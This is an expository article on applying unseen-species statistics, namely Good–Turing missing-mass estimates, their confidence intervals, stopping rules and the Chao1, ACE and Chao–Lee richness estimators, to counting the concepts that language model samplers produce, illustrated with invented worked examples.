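# Estimating how many concepts remain unseen in samples of language model output

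## What is sampled, what is counted and what can be missing

A language model is a program that continues text. It usually answers the same prompt differently each time because each step of its writing involves a random choice. To find the range of ideas a model can produce, researchers therefore have to collect many outputs and list the ideas in them, and the list will normally be incomplete. Using only the sample to estimate how many ideas are missing is a version of the unseen-species problem, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. Ecologists encountered the problem with insects, and linguists later did with authors' vocabularies. For language models, the unit of counting is a *concept*, which corresponds to a species in ecology and can be a theorem, a disease, a topic or anything else an output can mention.

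### Random text and temperature

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick one token at random, and adds that token to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the software picks an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

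*Temperature* is a setting that makes this choice more or less adventurous. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Any count of concepts depends on the sampling temperature, $T$. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$, lowering $T$ to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, so repeated sampling produces much the same text. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, set $T$ to 1 when they repeatedly asked nine models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases.

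Those prompts name a subject. Sampling without a topic constrains the output less, but a model still needs some text to continue, so researchers give it an opening that mentions no subject matter. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used openings such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and left out the markup that chat software normally puts around a user's message. Such openings still influence the text that follows.

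The object of study is therefore a *sampler*, which consists of the model, its prompt, its decoding settings (such as temperature) and the rule for extracting a concept from the text. A sampler may include a random choice among several prompts, as Kwon and Zou's does. The sampler must stay the same from one draw to the next for each concept to have a fixed probability of appearing.

### From raw text to a catalogue

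The first step is to run the sampler many times and save the texts. The second is to extract the concepts from each text and discard the wording. Each extracted concept is a *draw*, and $n$ is the number of draws. One text can contain several draws. In the theorem experiment of Li and colleagues, each query requested twenty theorems, so 30,000 queries gave 600,000 draws. The standard formulas assume that draws are independent, but items from the same answer are not, since a model that has just listed the Pythagorean theorem is unlikely to list it again two lines later. Twenty items from one answer are therefore weaker evidence than twenty separate answers.

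Some studies remove a model's inventions before counting. Li and colleagues, for example, looked up every theorem and disease in outside databases and dropped any they could not find.

The next step is to merge draws that name the same concept. A *merging rule* determines whether each pair of draws counts as one concept, as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" presumably should. The resulting list of distinct concepts observed so far is the *catalogue*, and its length is $S_{obs}$.

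The last step is to count how often each concept occurs, and then how many concepts occur exactly once, twice, three times and so on. These numbers of concepts are the *frequency counts* $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$. A concept seen once is a *singleton* and a concept seen twice is a *doubleton*. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) uses the word "bananas" as an example. The letters b and s occur once, n twice and a three times, so $f_1 = 2$, $f_2 = 1$ and $f_3 = 1$. The frequency counts don't record which letters occurred, and most estimators of the unseen use only these counts.

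Two sums always hold. Adding up the frequency counts gives the length of the catalogue, and adding them up with each one multiplied by its frequency gives the number of draws:

$$\sum_{r \ge 1} f_r = S_{obs}, \qquad \sum_{r \ge 1} r f_r = n.$$

In an invented example, a researcher takes 1,000 texts from one sampler, extracts one concept from each and applies one merging rule. The resulting catalogue contains 200 concepts.

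| Times seen | Number of concepts | Draws they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f_1 = 80$ | 80 |
| 2 | $f_2 = 30$ | 60 |
| 3 | $f_3 = 16$ | 48 |
| 4 | $f_4 = 10$ | 40 |
| 5 | $f_5 = 7$ | 35 |
| 6 | $f_6 = 5$ | 30 |
| 7 or more | 52 | 707 |
| All | $S_{obs} = 200$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |

The sample is lopsided, as samples of species and words usually are. About 52 concepts account for 707 of the 1,000 draws, close to 14 each, while 80 concepts appeared only once. The table has no row for $f_0$, the number of concepts that the sampler can produce but that did not appear in the 1,000 draws.

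### Three meanings of "coverage"

If the researcher now claims that the catalogue covers 95% of what the sampler produces, the claim could concern any of three quantities.

One is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the concepts not yet seen. It equals the chance that the next draw is new. One minus the missing mass is the *sample coverage*, which is a share of probability: a coverage of 95% means that 95 out of 100 future draws, on average, will repeat something already in the catalogue. In symbols, if concept $i$ has the probability $p_i$, it escapes $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so before any sampling the expected missing mass is

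$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses this same definition for the continuations of a given piece of text.

Another quantity is the number of unseen concepts, $f_0$. Adding $f_0$ to the number of concepts in the catalogue gives the *richness*, the total number of distinct concepts the sampler can produce. Each concept counts as one, however improbable it is.

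The remaining quantity is the number of new concepts that a further sample would contain. It depends on the size of the further sample, so statisticians state it for a given *extrapolation factor* $t$, the size of the further sample divided by that of the original. If the original sample has 1,000 texts, $t = 1$ means drawing another 1,000 and $t = 10$ means drawing another 10,000. An unseen concept with probability $p_i$ appears at least once in $m$ further draws with probability $1-(1-p_i)^m$, and summing this over the unseen concepts gives the expected number of new ones.

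Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the further-sample question contains the other two as its extremes. A further sample of one draw yields a new concept with a probability equal to the missing mass. A further sample without end eventually yields every unseen concept. Between those extremes the answers can come apart badly. Take two more invented samplers, each with 200 concepts in its catalogue after 1,000 draws:

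| | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen concepts | 50 | 50,000 |
| Probability of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Missing mass | 5% | 5% |
| Share of all concepts already in the catalogue | 80% | 0.4% |
| New concepts in the next 1,000 draws | about 32 | about 50 |
| New concepts in the next 100,000 draws | 50 | about 4,760 |

Sample coverage is 95% in both A and B, so the next output is equally likely to contain an unseen concept in either. But the sample from A includes most of its concepts, while the sample from B includes only a small fraction. Another 1,000 draws would not show this difference very clearly either.

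The missing mass is also meaningful in cases where the number of concepts may not be. I. J. Good, the statistician who first published a general method for estimating it, remarked that his main results would hardly change if the population contained infinitely many species. This matters for language models because it is far from obvious that the list of things a model could mention is finite.

### Butterflies, ciphers and Shakespeare

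The people who did the early work each needed a different one of these quantities. Steven Corbet, an entomologist at the British Museum, had the records of a large butterfly collection from Malaya. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) reports that it held 620 species, of which 118 appeared once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The collector had stopped taking common species after 24 specimens, so the counts are unreliable for common species but usable for rare ones. The statistician Ronald Fisher found that the logarithmic series fitted the counts well. In this series, the expected number of species with $r$ specimens is $\alpha x^r / r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $x$ is just below one. The formula has no finite value at $r = 0$, which corresponds to species missing from the collection. Fisher recognized that a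 collection by itself gives no indication of how many species it lacks, and that the true number is finite. He therefore treated the series as a good approximation when many species are very rare.

In the statistician Bradley Efron's later retelling, which Orlitsky and colleagues reprint, Corbet had trapped for two years and asked Fisher how many new species he would find in another two. This question about a further sample is the case $t = 1$.

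At about the same time, Alan Turing needed to estimate the probabilities of things he had rarely or never seen. He was working on the German navy's Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that, as part of the enciphering procedure, an operator picked a group of three letters from a book and disguised it with one of nine tables. Operators did not choose at random, so the codebreakers could find out which table was in use by undoing the disguise with each table in turn and checking whether the resulting groups were popular ones. There were 17,576 possible groups and not much data. Dividing the number of sightings by the sample size works poorly in this case because it gives probability zero to everything that has not yet occurred, including things that plainly can occur. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed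 and colleagues, 2025) notes the same difficulty with pairs of English words. Turing used the frequency counts of the whole sample to correct the estimate for each item.

Good had been Turing's statistical assistant, and he published the method with Turing's permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953). The paper discusses animals, vocabularies and chess openings, and it credits Turing but does not mention ciphers. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), a later memoir, dates Turing's statistical ideas to 1940 or 1941 and again describes the formula in terms of animals or words. According to Zabell, Good revealed its use against the naval Enigma only in 2000. The 1953 paper estimates the proportion of the population that belongs to species in the sample, but for the most part it does not estimate the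 number of species missing from the sample.

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use in his surviving works. Those works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different. He used 14,376 of these once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted counted every distinguishable arrangement of letters as a separate word, so "girl" and "girls" were two words. They first considered a question that a discovery could in principle settle: if someone found a new body of Shakespeare's work as large as the known one, how many new words would it contain? The original question is the limit of this one as the amount of new work grows without end. For that limit they found no upper bound, only a lower bound of roughly 35,000 words beyond those in the known works.

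They also stated that the sample in hand has to be typical of the further sample, so the forecast would fail if the newly found works were all business letters. The same condition applies to language models, and a researcher who changes the prompt halfway through sampling violates it.

### Why the rare concepts carry the information

In the invented sample of 1,000 draws, the 52 common concepts are nearly useless for judging what is absent, because concepts that common are almost never missed. A concept that comes up 14 times per 1,000 draws on average has less than one chance in a million of being absent from such a sample.

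By contrast, a concept with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 draws, about a 37% chance of appearing once and about an 18% chance of appearing twice. If the sampler has many such concepts, chance alone determines which are unseen, which appear once (singletons) and which appear twice (doubletons). The number of singletons and doubletons therefore gives some indication of how large the whole group is, including the concepts that were missed. Li and colleagues call them "near misses", items that almost went unobserved. A catalogue of 200 concepts that each appeared five times would probably be close to complete, whereas 1,000 draws that were all different would give no sign that the catalogue was nearing completion.

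Doubletons can help distinguish samplers that produce the same number of singletons. To leave 50 concepts unseen, sampler A must have about 136 concepts, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and these would also produce about 50 singletons and 25 doubletons. Sampler B's 50,000 very rare concepts would also produce about 50 singletons, but only about one doubleton in every forty such samples. A shortage of doubletons is therefore a sign that the rare part of the distribution consists of many very improbable concepts.

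This sign does not, however, show how many concepts are unseen. Suppose a sampler C spreads the same 5% of probability over 50 million concepts, at one in a billion each. In 1,000 draws, it would also produce about 50 singletons and practically no doubletons, so we could not distinguish it from B. The chance that the next draw is new is 5% for both, but their numbers of unseen concepts differ by a factor of a thousand.

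## The chance that the next output is new: the Good–Turing estimate

A sample of 1,000 draws cannot distinguish sampler B from sampler C, but it can estimate the chance that the next draw is new, which is 5% for both. The estimate is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws, $f_1/n$. It requires independent draws from one unchanging sampler, but no assumption about how many concepts exist or how probability is spread among them.

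### Why singletons stand in for the unseen

Suppose the researcher makes $n+1$ draws and looks at the last one. If its concept is absent from the first $n$ draws, then it is new relative to those $n$, and it is also a singleton in the full set of $n+1$. These are two descriptions of the same event. Under the first description, its probability is the expected missing mass after $n$ draws. Under the second, the order of independent draws makes no difference, so each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be a singleton, and that probability is the expected number of singletons divided by $n+1$. Therefore

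$$E[M_n] = \frac{E[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1},$$

where $M_n$ is the missing mass after $n$ draws and $f_1(n+1)$ is the number of singletons in $n+1$ draws.

Concept $i$ occurs exactly once in $n+1$ draws with probability $(n+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^n$, because it can appear in any of the $n+1$ positions and must be absent from the other $n$. Summing over concepts gives the expected number that occur exactly once. Dividing that by $n+1$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, which is the expected missing mass after $n$ draws. This identity is exact for every sampler, including one with infinitely many concepts.

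A researcher with $n$ draws can't count the singletons in $n+1$ draws, and so uses $f_1/n$. By the same identity, this is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after $n-1$ draws, so on average it slightly overestimates the missing mass after $n$. In the extreme case of a single draw, $f_1/n$ is always 1, which is the missing mass before the draw and is too high once one concept has been seen. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that the average excess equals the expected total probability of the singletons divided by $n$, so it lies between 0 and $1/n$. They also give a correction, which would change the estimate for the invented sample by about 0.00006, but remark that such corrections hardly matter because the random error is so much larger.

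The invented sample has 80 singletons in 1,000 draws, so the estimated missing mass is 0.08 and the estimated sample coverage is 0.92. About eight in every hundred further draws would fall outside the present catalogue. (The share of the catalogue that consists of singletons is 80 out of 200, or 40%, which is a different thing.)

The 200 known concepts account for all the draws, so their total estimated probability must fall to 92% to leave this 8% for unseen concepts. By the same argument, the concepts seen $r$ times have an estimated total probability of $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$. The 80 singletons made up 8% of the draws, but their estimated total probability is $2 \times 30/1{,}000$, or 6%, which is 0.00075 each instead of 0.001. The doubletons made up 6% of the draws, and their estimated total probability is 4.8%. In effect, each row's share of the draws moves up one row in the frequency table,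 and the singletons' 8% goes to the unseen concepts.

The number of doubletons, $f_2$, also indicates how fast the missing mass is falling. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), a paper on repeated queries to a generative model, estimates the change per draw as $-2f_2/n^2$. For the invented sample this is $-0.00006$, so another 100 draws should lower the missing mass from 0.080 to about 0.074.

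### The margin of error

Both the estimate and its target are random here, because another 1,000 draws would leave different concepts unseen. Warren Esty studied the difference between the two in *A normal limit law for a nonparametric estimator of the coverage* (1983). His result leads to the variance estimate

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(f_1 + 2f_2 - \frac{f_1^2}{n}\right)$$

and to a 95% interval of $f_1/n \pm 1.96\,s$. The first term reflects chance in how many concepts appear once, and the second reflects chance in which concepts go unseen. For the invented sample the bracket is $80 + 60 - 6.4 = 133.6$, so $s$ is about 0.0116 and the interval is $0.08 \pm 0.023$, or roughly 5.7% to 10.3%.

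*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) compares this interval with several others on simulated data. Leaving out the last term, $f_1^2/n$, made the interval a little wider but more likely to contain the true value, sometimes much more likely. In the invented sample, leaving it out widens the interval only from 0.0227 to 0.0232 on either side.

*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) derives a mean squared error of the same form as Esty's variance and finds that its largest value for any sampler is about $0.608/n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, that is a typical error of 0.025. The worst sampler has about 1,170 equally likely concepts, and its missing mass after 1,000 draws is around 43%, so the estimate is quite informative even in this worst case.

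Other estimators can improve on $f_1/n$ only to a limited extent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least $0.25/n$, which means a typical error of at least about 0.016 at $n = 1{,}000$. Esty (1986), in *The Efficiency of Good's Nonparametric Coverage Estimator*, compared $f_1/n$ with the best estimator for someone who knows that all concepts are equally likely. Even when they are equally likely, the efficiency of $f_1/n$ relative to that estimator is above 85% in large samples, and above 95% when the expected coverage is below one half.

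Esty's interval is an approximation for large samples. McAllester and Schapire derived bounds that hold for every distribution and every sample size. Their proof sets a probability threshold high enough that the sample almost certainly contains every concept above it. At $n = 1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the threshold is about 2.2%. When the sample does contain them all, every unseen concept is below the threshold, so replacing one draw with another can change the missing mass only slightly. The replacement can also change $f_1/n$ by at most $2/n$. By a general theorem, quantities that change this little when one draw is replaced are rarely far from their averages.

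The price of that generality is width. McAllester and Ortiz later found tighter inequalities, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a two-sided version with a margin of $1/n + 2.42\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$, where $\gamma$ is the permitted chance of failure. Applied to the invented sample at 95% confidence, the results are:

| Method | Missing mass |
|---|---|
| Esty's interval (approximate) | 5.7% to 10.3% |
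| McAllester and Ortiz, two-sided | 0 to 24% |
| McAllester and Schapire, upper bound only | at most 37% |
| McAllester and Schapire, two-sided | no information: the margin is about 2.08 |

Chang and colleagues point out that the last of these margins stays above 1 until the sample is well over 5,000 draws, and a margin above 1 is useless for a probability. In their simulations, newer bounds of this type contained the true value almost every time, so they were much wider than necessary. For ordinary use, Esty's interval or the slightly wider version describes the error more usefully.

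All of these methods assume independent draws, and real text can violate that assumption. Chang and colleagues randomly divided the singer Ariana Grande's tweets into two parts and used the first to predict how often words that were rare in it or absent from it would occur in the second. They did the same for the television host Jimmy Fallon. Most predictions held for words that appeared in the first part, but words absent from it occurred in the second more often than the interval allowed. One explanation they offer is that some topics come up in only one tweet. A word that occurs three times in one tweet and nowhere else is not counted in $f_1$, even though only one tweet contains it. The same could happen with a language model if the researcher counted every mention of a concept in a long output. The invented sample avoids this by taking one concept per text.

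### Samples that strain the formula

If all 1,000 draws are different, $f_1/n$ is 1 and the estimated coverage is zero. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni, in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, use a sample like this to show that raw frequencies assign zero probability to a new item even when the next draw is very likely to be one. The Good–Turing estimate of 1 is sensible but slightly too high, since the observed concepts must have some probability. If all concepts are equally likely, for example, 1,000 draws without a repeat have less than a 5% chance unless there are at least about 167,000 concepts, in which case the missing mass is above 99%.

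Esty's interval fails on this sample because the bracket is $1{,}000 + 0 - 1{,}000 = 0$, which gives the interval zero width. Without the last term, the interval runs from about 94% to 100%. Wagner and colleagues also studied samples dominated by rare items. They let the distribution change as $n$ grows, so that almost every item stays rare enough to appear only a few times, and proved that the error of the Good–Turing estimate still goes to zero under a convergence condition.

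The opposite case is a sample with no singletons, such as 200 concepts seen five times each. The estimate is zero, and since there are no doubletons either, Esty's interval is the single point zero. But 1,000 draws can't rule out a small missing mass. Chang and colleagues give another interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. For this sample it runs from 0 to about 0.0037, so the chance that the next draw is new could be as high as about 1 in 270. In their simulations, it worked well to use the Poisson interval when $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}$ is below 2 and the slightly wider version of Esty's interval otherwise.

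A sampler might instead produce one concept 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% evenly over a million others. A language model at a low temperature can be about this repetitive. Around ten of the 1,000 draws will be something other than the dominant concept, and they will almost always be ten different things. The estimate is then about 0.01, which is correct, but its standard error is about 0.003, so it could easily be 0.6% in one sample and 1.4% in the next. An error that is small in absolute terms can be large compared with the missing mass, and for some distributions this relative error does not vanish even in very large samples. The sample also has about 99% coverage even though it contains only about eleven of the million and one concepts.

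### Deciding when to stop

Since $f_1/n$ usually falls as sampling continues, some papers use it to judge whether the catalogue is good enough. *Sampling from Dirichlet populations* (2008), which works with a particular model of species probabilities, suggests stopping when the estimated chance of a new species is below a small value such as 0.01. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) plots $f_1/n$ as language model outputs accumulate and interprets a decay towards zero as a sign that "sampling has closed its space". If the rule were to stop when $f_1/n$ is below 1%, sampling would have to continue for the invented sample, where it is 8%.

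If the sample size is chosen in advance, passing this test is evidence that the missing mass is low, but it does not guarantee that it is below 1%. A sample of 1,000 with nine singletons and no doubletons passes with an estimate of 0.9%, but its 95% interval extends from about 0.3% to 1.5%. For the sampler with the 99% concept, the missing mass stays at practically 1%, yet about 46% of samples of 1,000 would pass. To bring the upper end of the interval below 1% at this sample size, the researcher could accept at most five singletons, and fewer if there were any doubletons. With the margin in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a two-sided guarantee for every possible distribution would take about 257,000 draws, even if none were singletons.

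Checking the rule after every draw makes the problem much worse. Suppose a sampler's most common concept has a probability of 50%. In a quarter of runs, the first two draws are both that concept, $f_1$ is zero, and the researcher stops with half of the probability unseen. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that, for a clustering algorithm run repeatedly from random starting points, a rule based only on Good–Turing may stop too early because the estimate varies so much in small samples. A minimum sample size helps. A researcher can also freeze the catalogue, make 1,000 fresh draws and count how many fall outside it. That proportion estimates the frozen catalogue's missing mass directly, and the decision to stop does not bias it.

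Even a correct figure of 1% doesn't determine the number of unseen concepts, so some researchers limit a different quantity. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026), sampling stops when an upper bound on the probability of the *most likely* unseen item falls below a chosen value $\varepsilon$. Given the data and the assumed model, the probability that no unseen item is more probable than $\varepsilon$ is then at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk. This suits someone who mainly wants to avoid missing anything the sampler produces often, but it puts no comparable limit on the total probability of unseen items. Sampler B's 50,000 unseen concepts each have a probability of one in a million, far below an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 1,000, but together they make up 5% of the probability.

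*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) raises the more practical objection that the usual coverage rules can be fragile when a process adds many artificial rare items to the sample. In language model output, paraphrases that the merging rule fails to combine are an obvious source of false singletons. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* treats its curves as upper bounds on novelty because its clustering leaves such paraphrases separate.

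The meaning of the estimate also changes if the sampler does. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems in which a model generates candidate discoveries, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model is retrained on the accepted ones. Good–Turing applied to one batch estimates the unseen probability for that batch and that version of the model. Further progress depends on the probability of *valid* items that no earlier batch has found. A batch can have many singletons that are false or already known from earlier rounds. It can also have very few because retraining has narrowed the model's output, and stopping then would leave valid discoveries unfound. *NOVA* therefore treats the estimate as a measure of diversity within a batch.

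### Attempts to improve on Good–Turing

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, start from the fact that $f_1/n$ is only the first term of an exact series:

$$E[M_n] = \frac{E[f_1]}{n} - \frac{E[f_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[f_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \cdots + (-1)^n \sum_i p_i^{\,n+1}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ draws. Every term except the last depends only on the expected frequency counts, and the last term shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Using the observed counts in the other terms gives an estimator with almost no bias. It was no more accurate overall in their experiments, because nearly all the error in both estimators comes from random variation.

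But the same expected value can be written in many other ways, using counts from the full sample and from its earlier parts. Each version gives an estimator with a different amount of random error. Lee and Böhme search among these estimators with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best. Scoring a candidate requires a guess at the underlying distribution, which the program builds from the Good–Turing estimate and a standard estimate of the number of unseen items.

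They tested the method on six kinds of distribution with 200 items each:

| Sample size | Average mean squared error, relative to Good–Turing | Runs in which the new estimator had the smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 88% |
| 200 | 77% | 96% |
| 400 | 84% | 96% |

A mean squared error 80% of Good–Turing's is a reduction of only about 11% in the typical error. With the same gain, the margin for the invented sample would go from 0.023 to about 0.020. The search took about seven minutes per estimator on average, which is short compared with the time needed to generate thousands of outputs, but the researcher has to repeat it for each sample. An estimator found for a highly uneven distribution did far worse on a uniform one. The method had the most trouble with the most lopsided distribution, in which an item's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. Its average error there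 was 103% of Good–Turing's at 100 draws and 88% at the two larger sizes. Samples of concepts from language models are often lopsided, so the gain may be smaller for them.

Han and colleagues address the broader task of estimating the probability of every item. The Good–Turing estimate for an item seen $r$ times is $(r+1)f_{r+1}/(n f_r)$, which can be erratic when the counts are small. If no concept in the invented sample appeared exactly seven times, the formula would assign zero probability to each of the five concepts that appeared six times. Practitioners therefore smooth the counts, or use raw frequencies for common items, and must choose where to switch.

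Han and colleagues replace this patchwork with *nonparametric maximum likelihood*. They treat the items' expected counts as draws from an unknown distribution and find the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. They then use it to predict the proportions of items seen $r$ and $r+1$ times, and substitute these predictions for $f_r$ and $f_{r+1}$ in the same formula. An item seen more often never gets a lower estimated probability than one seen less often.

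The benchmark is an ideal estimator that knows the full list of probabilities but not which item has which. *Regret* is the largest possible amount by which an estimator's average error exceeds that of the benchmark. The new method's regret shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, while the regret of a commonly used modification of Good–Turing shrinks no faster than about $n^{-1/2}$. The logarithmic factor in the proof is a fourteenth power, so the theorem guarantees little for a sample of 1,000.

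The experiments are more useful at that scale. With 10,000 possible items and samples of 1,000 to 50,000, the new method beat modified Good–Turing on uniform and moderately uneven distributions. On distributions with a long tail of rare items, Good–Turing did better on the smaller samples, but its advantage disappeared as the samples grew. The new method also did better over a wide range of sample sizes on words from *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring*. Han and colleagues then fitted it to *Hamlet* and applied the result to a 20% sample of each of 38 other Shakespeare plays. It beat modified Good–Turing on 32 of them, but the same fit did not carry over to Tolkien.

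Neither the theorem nor these experiments measure the error in the missing mass alone. The method also requires the total number of possible items, including those that don't appear in the sample. Han and colleagues set that number in the simulations, but it is unknown for the concepts a language model can produce.

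## The number of concepts still unseen: richness estimators and their limits

A sample gives a minimum for the unknown total number of concepts. For the invented sample of 1,000 draws, whose catalogue holds 200 concepts, the best-known estimator puts this minimum at about 307. A sample gives no maximum unless the researcher assumes something about how improbable a concept can be.

### A minimum from singletons and doubletons

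The Good–Turing figures for the invented sample give a rough lower bound on the number of unseen concepts. The unseen concepts share an estimated 8% of the probability, and a singleton has an estimated probability of 0.00075 on average. If each unseen concept were as probable as the average singleton, there would be 0.08/0.00075, or about 107, of them. But concepts that did not appear in 1,000 draws are on average less probable than concepts that appeared once, so it should take at least about 107 of them to make up the 8%.

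In symbols, the missing mass is $f_1/n$ and the average probability of a singleton is $2f_2/(n f_1)$, so the quotient is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. Adding it to the catalogue gives *Chao1*, which the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984:

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{obs} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 200 + \frac{6{,}400}{60} \approx 307.$$

The proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which $(\sum a_i b_i)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$ for any real numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$. A set of course notes, *Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness*, works through it for a fixed sample size. The expected numbers of unseen concepts, singletons and doubletons are

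$$E[f_0]=\sum_i (1-p_i)^n,\quad E[f_1]=\sum_i n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\quad E[f_2]=\sum_i \tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\,p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}.$$

Now let $a_i = (1-p_i)^{n/2}$ and $b_i = p_i(1-p_i)^{(n-2)/2}$. The squares of the $a_i$ add up to $E[f_0]$, the squares of the $b_i$ add up to $2E[f_2]/(n(n-1))$, and the products $a_i b_i$ add up to $E[f_1]/n$. Substituting these into the inequality and rearranging gives

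$$E[f_0] \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{(E[f_1])^2}{2E[f_2]}.$$

At $n = 1{,}000$ the factor $(n-1)/n$ makes no practical difference. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* avoids it by treating the number of times each concept appears as a Poisson variable. The inequality holds for expected counts, but Chao1 uses observed counts, so the estimate from a particular sample can exceed the true number by chance.

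The two sides are equal only when all concepts are equally likely. But common concepts add almost nothing to any of the three sums, so the bound is close whenever the *rare* concepts have similar probabilities. This is true of Sampler A from the first section, which produces about 50 singletons and 25 doubletons. These counts give $50^2/50 = 50$ unseen concepts, the correct number.

Sampler B's rare concepts are equally likely too, and its expected counts also give the right answer: $50^2/(2 \times 0.025) = 50{,}000$. But no sample contains a fortieth of a doubleton. In about 39 samples out of 40 there are no doubletons and the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore often use a bias-corrected form:

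$$S_{obs} + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}.$$

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ behave like independent Poisson counts, $f_1(f_1-1)$ averages $(E[f_1])^2$, and $1/(f_2+1)$ averages almost exactly $1/E[f_2]$ unless doubletons are scarce. For the invented sample, the formula gives $200 + 6{,}320/62$, or about 302. For sampler B without doubletons, it gives 1,225 unseen concepts instead of 50,000, and it gives the same 1,225 for sampler C, which has 50 million. With 1,000 draws, the formula can add at most 499,500 concepts, which happens when every draw is different.

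The usual variance formula for Chao1 gives a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 391 for the invented sample. This interval describes the uncertainty in the estimated minimum richness, so the true total could be far above 391.

### Dividing the catalogue by its coverage

Another simple estimator divides the 200 concepts in the catalogue by the estimated sample coverage, 0.92, which gives about 217. This would be correct if all concepts were equally likely, because the catalogue's share of the probability would then equal its share of the concepts. But 1,000 draws from 217 equally likely concepts would produce only about ten singletons, and the invented sample has 80. When probabilities are unequal, probable concepts are over-represented in the catalogue, so its share of the probability exceeds its share of the concepts and the estimate is too low.

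Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, met this problem when they paid online workers to name items such as US states. Workers named popular states such as California and New York far more often than others. To allow for such differences, the paper uses an estimator that Chao published with Shen-Ming Lee in 1992. It adds a term for how unequal the probabilities are:

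$$\hat S_{\text{Chao–Lee}} = \frac{S_{obs}}{\hat C} + \frac{f_1}{\hat C}\,\hat\gamma^2, \qquad \hat\gamma^2 = \max\!\left(\frac{S_{obs}}{\hat C}\cdot\frac{\sum_r r(r-1)f_r}{n(n-1)} - 1,\; 0\right).$$

Here $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$, and $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the concepts' probabilities divided by their mean.

The sum in $\hat\gamma^2$ gives great weight to common concepts, although how they share their draws has almost no bearing on how many concepts are missing. The invented sample has 52 concepts that appeared seven times or more and account for 707 draws. The estimate is about 310 if those draws are spread evenly, but about 2,490 if one concept appeared 350 times and the other 51 appeared seven times each.

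The abundance-based coverage estimator, or *ACE*, deals with this by applying the same kind of correction only to the rare concepts, usually those seen ten times or fewer, and then adding the number of common ones. The invented sample has separate counts only up to six, so the cut-off here is six, which puts 148 concepts and 293 draws in the rare group. Coverage within that group is $1 - 80/293$, or about 73%, and the estimated total is 294 concepts.

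### Raising the minimum

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, showed that Chao1 is the first in a series of rising lower bounds. Chao1 gives the number of unseen concepts in a population where every rare concept has the same probability, chosen to reproduce $f_1$ and $f_2$. The next bound allows two different probabilities and reproduces $f_1$ to $f_4$. For the invented sample, it gives about 160 unseen concepts, nearly all with a probability of about 0.45 in 1,000. The bound with three probabilities, which reproduces $f_1$ to $f_6$, gives 238.

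| Estimator | Estimated total for the invented sample |
|---|---|
| Catalogue divided by coverage | 217 |
| ACE, with the cut-off at six | 294 |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 302 |
| Chao1 | 307 |
| Chao–Lee | 310 to 2,490, depending on the common concepts |
| Lower bound from $f_1$ to $f_4$ | 360 |
| Lower bound from $f_1$ to $f_6$ | 438 |

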